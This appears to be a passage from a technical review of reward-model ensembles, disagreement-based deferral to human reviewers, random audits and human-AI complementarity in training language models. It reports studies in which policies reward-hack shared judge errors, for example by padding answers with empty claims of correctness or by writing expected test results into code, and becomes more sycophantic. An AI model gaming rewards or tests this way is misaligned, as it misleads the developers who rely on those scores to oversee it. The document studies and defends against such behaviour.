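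### Can caution make later hacking worse?

Developers often train a model on a fixed set of preferences before reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that making this earlier training more cautious leads to more reward hacking during reinforcement learning. If this held for every kind of caution, it would count against discounting contested rewards.

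The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation at three settings of β, which here controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. They measured damage by adding up the amounts by which growth in this reward exceeded growth in correct answers. The total was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

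Their proposed explanation has three steps:

1. Cautious training concentrates the policy on a narrow range of responses.
2. The reward models saw few responses of that kind in training, so they disagree about them.
3. Reinforcement learning finds responses that some of the reward models overrate. A narrow policy also has fewer ways to improve honestly, so more of its learning goes into these errors.

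The measurements give this explanation little support. The entropy of the policies' outputs, a measure of their variety, was almost the same at all three settings (0.81 to 0.82). The most cautious policy's responses were closer to the reward models' training data, not further away. Only the disagreement changed as predicted, rising from 1.80 to 2.09. The theoretical argument is also inconsistent, because the paper states that entropy falls as β rises, but the proof in its appendix reaches the opposite result.

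The damage figures are fragile. Three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. For most of the training, correct answers had grown more than the reward, and the measure excludes those periods. It also divides by the starting scores, which can produce enormous values if a score starts near zero. At the lowest β, the gap reached about minus three million. β also set the strength of the KL penalty during reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the earlier and later phases.

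Even if the finding holds up, it doesn't apply directly to the methods in this section. Sahoo and colleagues varied how far the policy could move from its starting point, not how much weight disputed scores received. During reinforcement learning, their policies maximised the ensemble's average score, with no penalty for disagreement. In the hacking they describe, the policy exploits responses that only some of the reward models overrate. Taking the minimum score or penalising variance is meant to prevent this. The result is a reason not to treat a cautious first phase as a substitute for a reliable reward later.

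### What the policy doesn't learn

Discounting and dropping reuse scores that the system already has, so neither adds information about which reward model was right. The reward models don't change, so they will disagree again about the next response of the same kind. The policy learns nothing from contested cases that are dropped, and it learns to avoid those that are discounted, whether or not they were good.

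Dropping contested rollouts does little harm if they are spread evenly across subjects, but they may be concentrated in one. Suppose judges contest 5% of all rollouts, and half of those concern rare diseases, which make up 5% of the prompts. The filter then removes half of the rollouts about rare diseases. If the judges contest all the responses to a prompt, the group has no uncontested rewards to average, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

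Liu and colleagues tried to use the dropped rollouts without new labels by storing them and reusing them 10, 20 or 50 steps later, weighted by how the policy had changed in the meantime. With the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, the policies scored between 0.248 and 0.284, compared with 0.295 for a similar run that discarded the rollouts. The policy's later behaviour evidently could not replace a judgment of the rollouts.

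Dropping contested rewards works well with human review because training does not have to wait for a verdict. The system can immediately set a contested rollout's advantage to zero and queue the rollout for review. Once the reviewer's label has improved the reward models, the system should need to drop fewer rollouts of that kind.

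## Does disagreement reveal which rewards are wrong?

All three ways of handling a contested score assume that contested scores are more likely to be wrong than the rest. The evidence for this is mixed for language models, and one kind of error can't be detected from disagreement.

### An early negative result

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles of reward models on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Every member started as a copy of the same small language model (417 million parameters) with a new, random final layer. They trained each member on a different random half of the comparisons, counting each comparison twice.

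The system could learn from 4,096 comparisons out of about 93,000. At each step it drew 16 at random and kept one of them, chosen in one of four ways:

- at random
- the one whose predicted preference was closest to 50-50
- the one on which the members' predictions varied most
- the one to which a randomly chosen member gave the highest predicted reward

Over five training runs, none of the other methods did significantly better than random choice.

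This could have happened even if disagreement tracked error well, for example if all the comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving tested the link directly. They trained one model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained a new ensemble on labels drawn from those predictions, so they could measure how far each of the ensemble's predictions was from the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error (1 for a perfect match, 0 for no relation) was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

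Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, though starting from such a model greatly reduces the number of human labels needed. They suggest that thousands of members might be varied enough, or that developers may have to pretrain several models separately. Their experiment covered a single task, and the system could only choose from existing pairs. A system that created new pairs might have found more informative ones.

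### Later evidence

The models in that experiment are tiny by current standards, but some newer results are also negative. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested selection in online preference training, where the policy learns from labels on its own latest responses. The method first picked cases where the policy was uncertain, then filtered the response pairs by the gap between their rewards. Random choice with the same budget was hard to beat. The paper raises the possibility that a modern model's responses are already so varied and relevant that selection adds little.

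By contrast, *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) used disagreement between two models to predict which answers to mathematics problems were wrong. It averaged the disagreement over the 100 tokens where it was strongest. Given a right and a wrong answer, this measure identified the wrong one 77% of the time on one test set and 85% on another, compared with 72% and 82% for a single model's own uncertainty. However, these were problems with definite solutions, not reward scores. Xu and colleagues also got better results from sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge than from sending random ones, but they measured uncertainty by distance from the training data instead of disagreement.

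*RewardUQ* (2026) may help explain the mixed results. It compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the model's size and starting point matter most. Most earlier work started from a general language model, but one already tuned for scoring would have been better. Gleave and Irving's ensemble was at a disadvantage in both respects because it was small and started from a general model.

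*RewardUQ* also measures how often a reward model is both confident and wrong. The model gives each response a range of plausible scores, and its verdict on a pair of responses counts as confident if their ranges do not overlap. If A's range is 4 to 6 and B's is 2 to 3, the model confidently ranks A above B. If people prefer B, the verdict is a confident error, and a deferral system that relies on these ranges would keep it instead of sending the pair to a human reviewer.

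### Shared and individual errors

Afrin and Shihab, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why some errors cause no disagreement. Each judge's score for a response has three parts:

score = true quality + shared error + individual error

Averaging the judges' scores partly cancels their individual errors but leaves the shared error unchanged, because every judge makes it. Disagreement depends on how far each score is from the average. Subtracting the average removes both the true quality and the shared error, so disagreement reflects only the individual errors.

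Here are four invented sets of scores from five judges, for a response whose true quality is 5:

| | Scores | Average | Error of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual errors that cancel | 7, 4, 5, 3, 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Three judges make the same error | 10, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 8 | +3 | 6 |
| All five make the same error | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | +3 | 0 |

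Sending a reward to a human reviewer when five judges disagree works well if three of them make the same error, because their scores differ from the other two. If the judges' errors cancel out, the average is already correct and the review is unnecessary. If all five make the same error, they agree with each other, so the wrong reward is kept without review.

The same pattern appears in the general formulas. Let each of J judges have an error variance of σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. Then

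expected disagreement = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1) / J

variance of the average's error = σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J

Disagreement here is the variance of the scores divided by J, not J − 1. For five judges with an error variance of 1, the formulas give:

| Correlation of errors | Expected disagreement | Variance of the average's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
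| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The two columns always add up to 1, so as the judges' errors become more correlated, disagreement falls by exactly as much as the error of their average rises. At a correlation of 0.9, the judges seem to agree closely, but their average is barely more reliable than a single judge.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

If all five judges give a response an 8, its true quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every judge scoring it three points too high. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can tell the two apart. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Adding more judges doesn't help if they make the same error.

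The missing information has to come from a source outside the ensemble, such as a person or a program that checks the answer. The judges can also be compared with another model, but that model's mistakes will look like errors that all the judges share. Suppose five judges have independent errors, and the error of their average score has a variance of 0.20. If the outside model's errors have a variance of 0.50, the measured variance will be 0.70, even though the judges are no worse.

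Using two outside standards can solve this problem if their errors are unrelated. Let a be the error of the judges' average, and s₁ and s₂ the errors of the standards. The measured errors are then a − s₁ and a − s₂. Their product, averaged over many responses, equals the variance of a because the other terms average to zero. Unrelated errors are hard to achieve when the standards are models. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the latter, the choice of standard would therefore largely determine which judges looked wrong.

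### How often real judges make the same errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between errors for many combinations of language models. They convert it into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. They also compared panels of different sizes on the same 400 pairs of responses:

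| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All six frontier models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The most accurate judges shared the most errors. The GPT, Claude and Grok models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, although they come from three companies. The cause is unclear. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each pair hardly changed the correlation among the frontier models' errors. Training three of the small models with GRPO slightly lowered the correlation between their errors, so that kind of training doesn't seem to explain the shared errors.

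Frontier and small models share few errors with each other, with an average correlation of only 0.07. That may seem to make a small model the ideal second judge, but it is also wrong far more often. The effect on deferral follows from these averages. Suppose the first judge is a frontier model with 92% accuracy, and the system defers every pair on which a second judge disagrees with it:

| Second judge | Pairs deferred | First judge's errors caught | Error rate on the pairs kept |
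|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 8.0% |
| A frontier model from another company | 6.5% | 40% | 5.1% |
| A small open-weight model | 35% | 55% | 5.5% |

The small model catches more errors but sends more than five times as many pairs to reviewers, and the pairs the system keeps are no more accurate. Disagreement from the frontier model is a much better sign of an error. When that model disagrees, the first judge is wrong half the time, compared with 8% overall. Still, 60% of the first judge's errors cause no disagreement.

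Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Of 1,000 test items, all nine were right on 290 and wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on less than one item. Assuming they gave the same wrong answer as each other on each of the 51, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. Half of the confusions on those items came from calling something a contradiction when it wasn't.

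### False alarms

Reward models sometimes disagree about scores but agree about which response is better. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't fix the overall level of a reward model's scores, and that this level can even differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose one model scores every medical answer three points higher than a second model does, and every poem three points lower. If the two models have the same overall average, adjusting for those averages changes nothing. The models still give every response different scores, but they rank the responses to each prompt in the same order.

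Reviewing such a case would waste the reviewer's time, because the constant is the same for every response to a prompt and disappears when the training algorithm subtracts the group's mean. The constant still raises the measured disagreement. In the example, each model is 1.5 points from their average, which adds 1.5², or 2.25, to the variance. Comparing the models' score differences within a pair of responses avoids this. With a larger group, one can subtract each model's average score for that prompt before measuring disagreement.

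Eisenstein and colleagues instead fix the constant during training by adding a small penalty for each pair:

penalty = η × (score of A + score of B)²

Scores of 12 and 10 give a penalty of 484η, while scores of 1 and −1 give none, even though both pairs differ by two points. The models therefore learn to centre their scores on zero.

Some disagreement has sources other than these constants. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten scoring layers on top of one frozen language model. Even though the layers shared that model, the variance of their scores for a response averaged more than 4 on each of four test sets. The difference between the scores of the better and the worse response also varied substantially between layers, which constants alone cannot explain. Differences in scale might explain part of it, since doubling a layer's scores doubles every difference without changing any ranking.

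This design is popular because it reduces the compute an ensemble needs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, uses it to choose which preference data to collect. But all the scoring layers take the frozen model's representation of a response as input. If that representation doesn't capture a flaw, none of the layers can detect it, however much their scores differ for other reasons.

### What training does to the signal

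All these figures describe ordinary responses. During reinforcement learning, the policy searches for responses with high scores, and errors that all the judges share are an easy way to get them. Afrin and Shihab calculate how much a simple kind of search can gain. Suppose a system generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the judges' errors follow a normal distribution and average zero for the prompt, the expected error of the winning score is at most

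√(2 × variance of the average's error × log K)

For 32 responses, this limit is 1.2 points when the five judges' errors are independent and 2.5 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.9. The formula does not cover a policy that keeps adapting to the judges, and such a policy could do more damage.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch in each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same data to produce reward models. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

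This favours deferral, because more rollouts reach a reviewer as the policy's outputs become less familiar. It also supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion about shared pretraining. In one test of summaries, a single reward model chose the best of several sampled responses, and its choice beat the starting model's response 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for five reward models with the same pretraining and 90% for five with different pretraining.

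Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent five forms of reward hacking:

- Answers to users' questions turned into lists. The share of answers in this format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied much longer passages from the original posts.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became very short.
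- These short summaries also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

The members of the ensemble all rewarded these habits, so they disagreed little. Eisenstein and colleagues give a likely reason. Ensembles tend to disagree about close comparisons but underestimate their uncertainty far from the training data. In the Reddit data, for example, people preferred slightly longer summaries, so every reward model could learn to favor length, even in summaries far longer than any in its training data. Measuring a response's distance from the training data, as Xu and colleagues do, might catch such cases.

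Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw the same problem with LLM judges. They trained a small model on school mathematics problems, and its reward was the probability that a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy judged its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with further training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions had come to rely on empty claims, such as that the answer was "the only logical conclusion", or on repeating the final answer many times.

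They then averaged the verdicts of four judges: the policy itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again. The policy had found patterns of bad reasoning that most of the judges accepted. A dissenting judge could still have triggered a human review in some of these cases. Rentschler and Roberts used only the average, so they did not test whether deferral would also have failed.

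A more direct comparison comes from Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained one policy to exploit a reward model while a second network, the auditor, learned to recognise the exploits. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activity instead of its score. In later training, it reduces the reward of any response that it considers exploitative. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, and how often it cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test results into its code:

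| Training method | Gave in to the user | Cheated on code |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| One reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained on cases that caused disagreement | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model with the auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

Ensembles reduced the hacking, but much of it remained. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that the reward models had all learned from the same training data. The auditor also had the advantage of learning from exploits that a policy had deliberately searched for. But retraining the reward model on those exploits still left the two rates at 43.1% and 32.3%.

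The reward model's scores gave little indication that a response was an exploit. Among responses scored above 0.85, Beigi and colleagues counted 303 programming exploits and only two genuine solutions. The auditor distinguished the two well. In a balanced sample from all the tasks, the average probability it assigned to a response being genuine was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits.

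A developer could therefore use an auditor to send suspicious rollouts to a person even when all the reward models agree. The auditor needs access to the reward model's internal activity, which the makers of commercial judges rarely give. It also needs training examples of the kind of problem it is meant to catch. Auditors trained on flattery or overlong answers did little better than chance at spotting cheating on code.

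### Auditing the rewards that nobody contests

The usual way to find errors that all the judges share is to have humans also review a random sample of the scores the judges agree on. Random selection doesn't depend on the judges' opinions, so it can reveal these errors.

Auditing the scores an ensemble agrees on can show how many errors reviewers would miss by checking only the disagreements. Suppose an ensemble scores 10,000 rollouts and disagrees about 1,000, and reviewers find that 300 of those 1,000 scores are wrong. If 5% of the other 9,000 scores are wrong, the agreed set contains 450 errors. Contested scores are six times as likely to be wrong, but most of the errors are among the agreed scores. An audit of 300 agreed scores would find about 15 errors, which puts the error rate for agreed scores at roughly 3% to 8%.

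If random audits find no errors, the error rate is probably low but may not be zero. If the rate were 1%, 300 audits would find no errors only about 5% of the time, so finding none puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee uses the same calculation. When no errors are found, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits. At five minutes each, 300 audits take 25 hours, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 audits and 250 hours.

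Small samples can also help correct training. Rentschler and Roberts repeated their experiment but gave the judge the true answer on a random 10% of the problems. Accuracy no longer collapsed. With true answers on just 1% of problems, it declined only slightly. One possible reason is that the reward was the logarithm of the judge's probability. If the judge assigns a high probability to an empty formula, all responses to a problem earn nearly the same reward, and the policy learns little from comparing them. When the judge has the true answer, its probability for a wrong solution might fall from 99% to 0.1%, which lowers the reward by about 6.9. A few problems with such large differences could outweigh many with tiny ones. Human audits may have less effect, because people can be wrong and their verdicts often arrive late.

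Audits can still miss rare errors. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of rollouts, 300 audits have a 74% chance of missing it. The overall error rate can also be low even when one subject has a serious problem. If 0.5% of the prompts concern drug doses and every agreed score for them is wrong, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 audits covers such a prompt. A developer can audit important subjects separately, but a limit of 1% then requires 300 clean audits for each. With 20 subjects, that is 6,000 audits, or 500 hours of work.

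The policy also changes during the audit. If a developer spreads 300 audits evenly over a training run, only 30 fall in the last tenth. Finding no errors in those 30 is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 9.5% in the final policy. Successful exploits tend to spread, which makes them easier to find. Once an exploit appears in 10% of rollouts, 30 audits have a 96% chance of including at least one. But by then the policy has learned it, so the developer may have to return to an earlier version.

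Audits are better at estimating how often rewards are wrong than at limiting the damage. Afrin and Shihab developed a method that uses labelled pairs to guarantee a limit on how far a search can exploit an average score. With 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems, the guarantee was valid but no tighter than the limits of the scoring scale. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs.

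These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every wrong reward. If they notice only half, 300 clean audits show that the error rate is below about 2%, not 1%. Audits would never catch an exploit that fools both the reviewers and the judges.

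## Do people judge the deferred cases better than the model?

Under the optimal deferral rule, a reviewer who is less accurate than the automatic scorer overall can still be worth asking if they are more accurate on the deferred cases. Two projects had people and models judge the same items. In the first, on fact-checking, people were clearly better than the AI on items where the AI's confidence was low. In the second, which covered eight tasks related to AI safety, people could have corrected many of the models' errors, but no tested rule reliably identified the cases where the people were right.

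### Deferring doubtful fact-checks

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave users around the start of 2024. Three trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the correct answer.

The automatic checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes and reached a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33. They used the majority verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.61. Like other ensembles, this method gives a wrong answer high confidence when all the runs make the same error.

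The human raters were 475 people from Prolific, a website for hiring study participants, and had no special training in fact-checking. One rater working alone was right on 75.1% of the sentences. A majority vote of five or six raters was right on 80.6%, still below the AI's 87.7%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is also below the AI.)

The system then sent people every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower:

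| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI accuracy | Human majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | about 82% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The top row follows from the other two. People also found the doubtful sentences harder, but their accuracy fell by only about 11 points between the two sets, while the AI's fell by 32.

Deferring 280 sentences to people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The AI was right on about 1,513 of the 1,638 sentences it kept. On the 280 deferred sentences, the AI was right on 169 and people were right on 200, so deferral raised the total correct from 1,682 to 1,713. The 1.6-point gain equals the share of sentences deferred (14.6%) multiplied by how much more accurate people were on them (10.8 points).

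Perfect reviewers would have raised the total to only 93.5%, because the AI made 111 of its errors in the deferred set and 125 in the set it kept. The reviews also took a lot of time for what they achieved. At the raters' average speed of 25 sentences an hour, collecting five or six ratings for each of the 280 sentences takes about 61 hours, or two hours for every additional correct verdict.

Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same sentences, which biases the result upward, so the gain could be smaller on new sentences. But the gain doesn't depend on using exactly 0.62, because other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

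### What to show the reviewer

The AI had already searched the web for each deferred sentence, so its findings might help the reviewer. They might also mislead, since the AI was less accurate than people on this set. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 raters. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows the average accuracy of single raters on the 280 sentences, split by whether the AI's own verdict was right:

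| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus the AI's explanations and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's verdicts and explanations often accepted its mistakes, and they did worse than chance on the sentences it got wrong. This still happened when the screen displayed several warnings that the AI could be mistaken, when raters were offered double their hourly pay for getting at least 80% right, and when they were also shown the AI's confidence.

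Quotes and search results helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The quotes came word for word from web pages, so a rater could use them even if the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion. Search results without selected quotes made no difference. Another group saw two AI outputs that argued for opposite verdicts and was 64.9% accurate, slightly below the unassisted group. These raters had twice as much text as any other group and may have ignored much of it.

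The benefit of quotes is less certain than the harm of verdicts. The overall gain of six points had a p-value of 0.023 and was the only significant gain among nine kinds of help. If none of the nine had an effect, the chance of at least one result that strong would be roughly one in five.

To get enough ratings for majority votes, the researchers then gave quotes and search results to 264 raters. The majority was right on 84.5% of the deferred sentences, which raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

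### What practice changed

Comparing 91.3% with 89.3% overstates the value of the quotes. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, when the task was new to the raters, whereas the 264 could include people who had taken part before. A third round gave a fairer comparison, because it tested assisted and unassisted raters at the same time:

| Raters | Accuracy of the whole system |
|---|---|
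| First round, no help | 89.3% |
| Later round, quotes and search results | 91.3% |
| Third round, no help | 90.3% |
| Third round, quotes and search results | 90.5% |
| Third round, the AI's full output | 88.9% |

By the third round, single unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. On the deferred set they reached 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second round. Quotes no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the full output, including explanations, verdicts and confidence, now lowered their accuracy on the deferred set from 74.1% to 70.0%. Skilled raters probably gain less from quotes they could have found themselves, and lose more when they adopt a wrong verdict.

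The study did not track individual raters, so weaker raters dropping out could explain some of the improvement. Still, a reviewer who checks rollouts for weeks will resemble the experienced raters more than the new ones. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adjusting both the threshold and the help they give reviewers.

### Opportunity and risk

Human accuracy on a deferred set combines the AI errors that people correct with the correct answers that they overturn. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measure the two separately:

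opportunity = share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong

risk = share of cases where the human is wrong and the AI is right

Deferral improves on the AI if reviewers correct more of its verdicts than they wrongly overturn. Among the 280 doubtful sentences in the fact-checking study, a single unassisted rater would correct about 68 of the AI's 111 errors but overturn about 49 of its 169 correct verdicts. The rater would therefore judge this set better than the AI, but by only about 19 sentences.

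A perfect router would pick the correct answer whenever either side had it:

accuracy of a perfect router = AI accuracy + opportunity

The router's gain over the AI or people, whichever is more accurate, is the smaller of opportunity and risk. If the AI is more accurate, the gain is the opportunity, which comes from correcting the AI's errors. If people are more accurate, the gain is the risk, which comes from keeping correct AI answers that people would overturn.

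Shi and colleagues collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. In all, 416 raters made 35,613 judgments, with three people judging every item without help and three more under each of two forms of assistance. The majority answer counted as the human answer. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows accuracy on the portion held back for testing, with unassisted raters:

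| Task | Sonnet | People | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking answers about cultures true or false | 72.8% | 71.0% | 83.7% |
| Picking the reply that a user preferred | 53.4% | 46.1% | 70.4% |
| Deciding whether a household robot should refuse a task | 78.3% | 84.7% | 88.3% |
| Judging whether an AI's message is deceptive | 46.6% | 46.9% | 61.5% |
| Solving reasoning puzzles | 49.2% | 39.9% | 60.5% |
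| Answering factual questions | 81.2% | 80.4% | 91.2% |
| Judging when groups of people should be treated differently | 84.5% | 37.9% | 91.4% |
| Spotting suspicious behaviour by an AI agent | 68.9% | 61.0% | 84.9% |

Over all 3,957 items, Sonnet was right on 65.3% and people on 62.5%. Only people were right on 12.7% of the items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. A router that always chose the correct judge when the two disagreed would therefore reach 78.0%, or 76.6% with Gemini in place of Sonnet.

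That ceiling is inflated because the measure counts lucky guesses. If a person and a model both guess on a yes-or-no question, the person is right and the model wrong a quarter of the time. A perfect router would score 75%, but no real router could beat 50%. When raters and Sonnet had to pick the reply that a user preferred, both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so much of the apparent room for improvement there is probably luck.

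People complemented Sonnet better than a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, did. On the test items, the correlation between correct answers was 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini, but only about 0.41 for a model and people. A perfect router would reach 74.9% accuracy with the two models and 79.1% with Sonnet and people. Unassisted raters were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. These results support asking a person instead of another model, but Gemini was no stronger than Sonnet, so they don't show what a much better judge would add.

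Some of the human corrections followed clear patterns:

- In reports about insider trading, people cleared 31 honest messages that Sonnet had called deceptive. Sonnet cleared only two that people had wrongly flagged.
- On robot tasks with explicit instructions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused two that people accepted. But people also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet correctly accepted.
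- When Sonnet marked more than one answer about a culture as true, people won 96 of the 119 disagreements in which one side was right. When it marked exactly one, Sonnet won 133 of 153.

A router could use patterns like these, but Shi and colleagues found them by looking at the results, so the patterns need testing on new items.

### Why assisted raters corrected fewer errors

In one form of assistance, Sonnet offered three possible answers, each with a short reason. Raters saw them in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, to discourage them from just choosing the answer it was most confident in. In the other, Gemini broke the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

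| Raters | Overall accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Perfect router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 76.3% | 36.7% | 78.0% |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 83.6% | 20.6% | 72.4% |
| Unassisted, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 77.6% | 36.2% | 76.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 64.5% | 89.1% | 21.8% | 71.4% |

Raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, and it rose with Gemini's help. But they corrected far fewer of the model's errors, and the best result a router could achieve fell by more than five points in both cases. A developer who tracked only the raters' accuracy would have judged Gemini's help a success.

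This may have happened because raters relied on the models' answers. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time when judging deception and 16% when choosing between replies. The reasons beside each answer may have revealed which one was Sonnet's top answer. Gemini was supposed to leave the difficult parts to people, but it filled in 96% of the answers on the questions about cultures. It left nothing blank in 86.5% of those sessions, so raters mostly reviewed what it had written.

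In one of the deception items, for example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then sent its manager a report that mentioned the tips. All three unassisted raters gave the correct label, "not deceptive". Sonnet's list included both answers, with a reason for each, and all three raters who saw it chose "deceptive". They were less confident than the unassisted raters, so they seem to have accepted the answer despite doubting it. The model was unsure enough about this item that a router would have sent it to a person, who would have corrected the error only if they had not seen the model's suggestions.

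Splitting up a question can also make a model's preference look like careful reasoning. For one pair of chatbot replies, one question Gemini generated was which reply validated the user's concern in more detail. Its answer was "B", and its final answer was that B was better overall. All three assisted raters chose B, but the user and all three unassisted raters preferred A.

Accuracy on detailed plans for unsafe robot tasks was also lower with AI help, at 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and 84.9% with Gemini's questions, compared with 89.7% without help. The groups were separate, and the records do not establish that Shi and colleagues assigned raters to them at random. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgments about robots, so a few careful raters could account for some of the difference. The fall in corrected errors across the whole collection is harder to explain this way, and it matches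 what happened when fact-checkers saw the AI's verdicts.

### Routers that missed the opportunity

Shi and colleagues then tried to choose between the human and the AI answer without knowing which was right. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a way of measuring the model's confidence, a way of rescaling it, and a pairing of a model with assisted or unassisted raters. In each configuration they compared the available routing rules:

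- Use whichever side is more confident.
- Use the human answer if the model's confidence is below a threshold.
- Estimate each side's chance of being right from both confidences, and use the side with the higher chance.

Even with the rule that did best on the test items, the average configuration scored 0.3 points below the better single source.

This is a strict standard, because the better source differs between datasets and a developer may not know which it is. Across all test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted people raised accuracy by 0.9 points, to 68.0%. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%. With hindsight, a developer could have matched the 68.0% by sending every robot task to people and everything else to Sonnet.

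When paired with Gemini, the threshold rule sent people only 54 of 3,163 items and made 15 of the 418 available corrections. The rule that estimated how likely people and Gemini each were to be right never chose people. Using the judgment of whichever was more confident, people or Gemini, made 86 corrections.

The model was fully confident in many of the errors that people could have corrected. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet's five runs all gave the same wrong answer in 39 cases that people got right. Three routers, one using agreement between runs and two using a language model that read the question, all missed the same roughly 59% of available corrections on the robot, deception and agent tasks. On the other five datasets, only 3% to 4% of available corrections were missed by all three.

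Low confidence was also an unreliable guide, because sending uncertain cases to a person helped with one task and hurt with another. When at most three of Sonnet's five runs agreed on a question about cultures, people were right in 33 disagreements and Sonnet was right in 17. On reasoning puzzles with the same level of agreement, people were right in 11 and Sonnet was right in 17.

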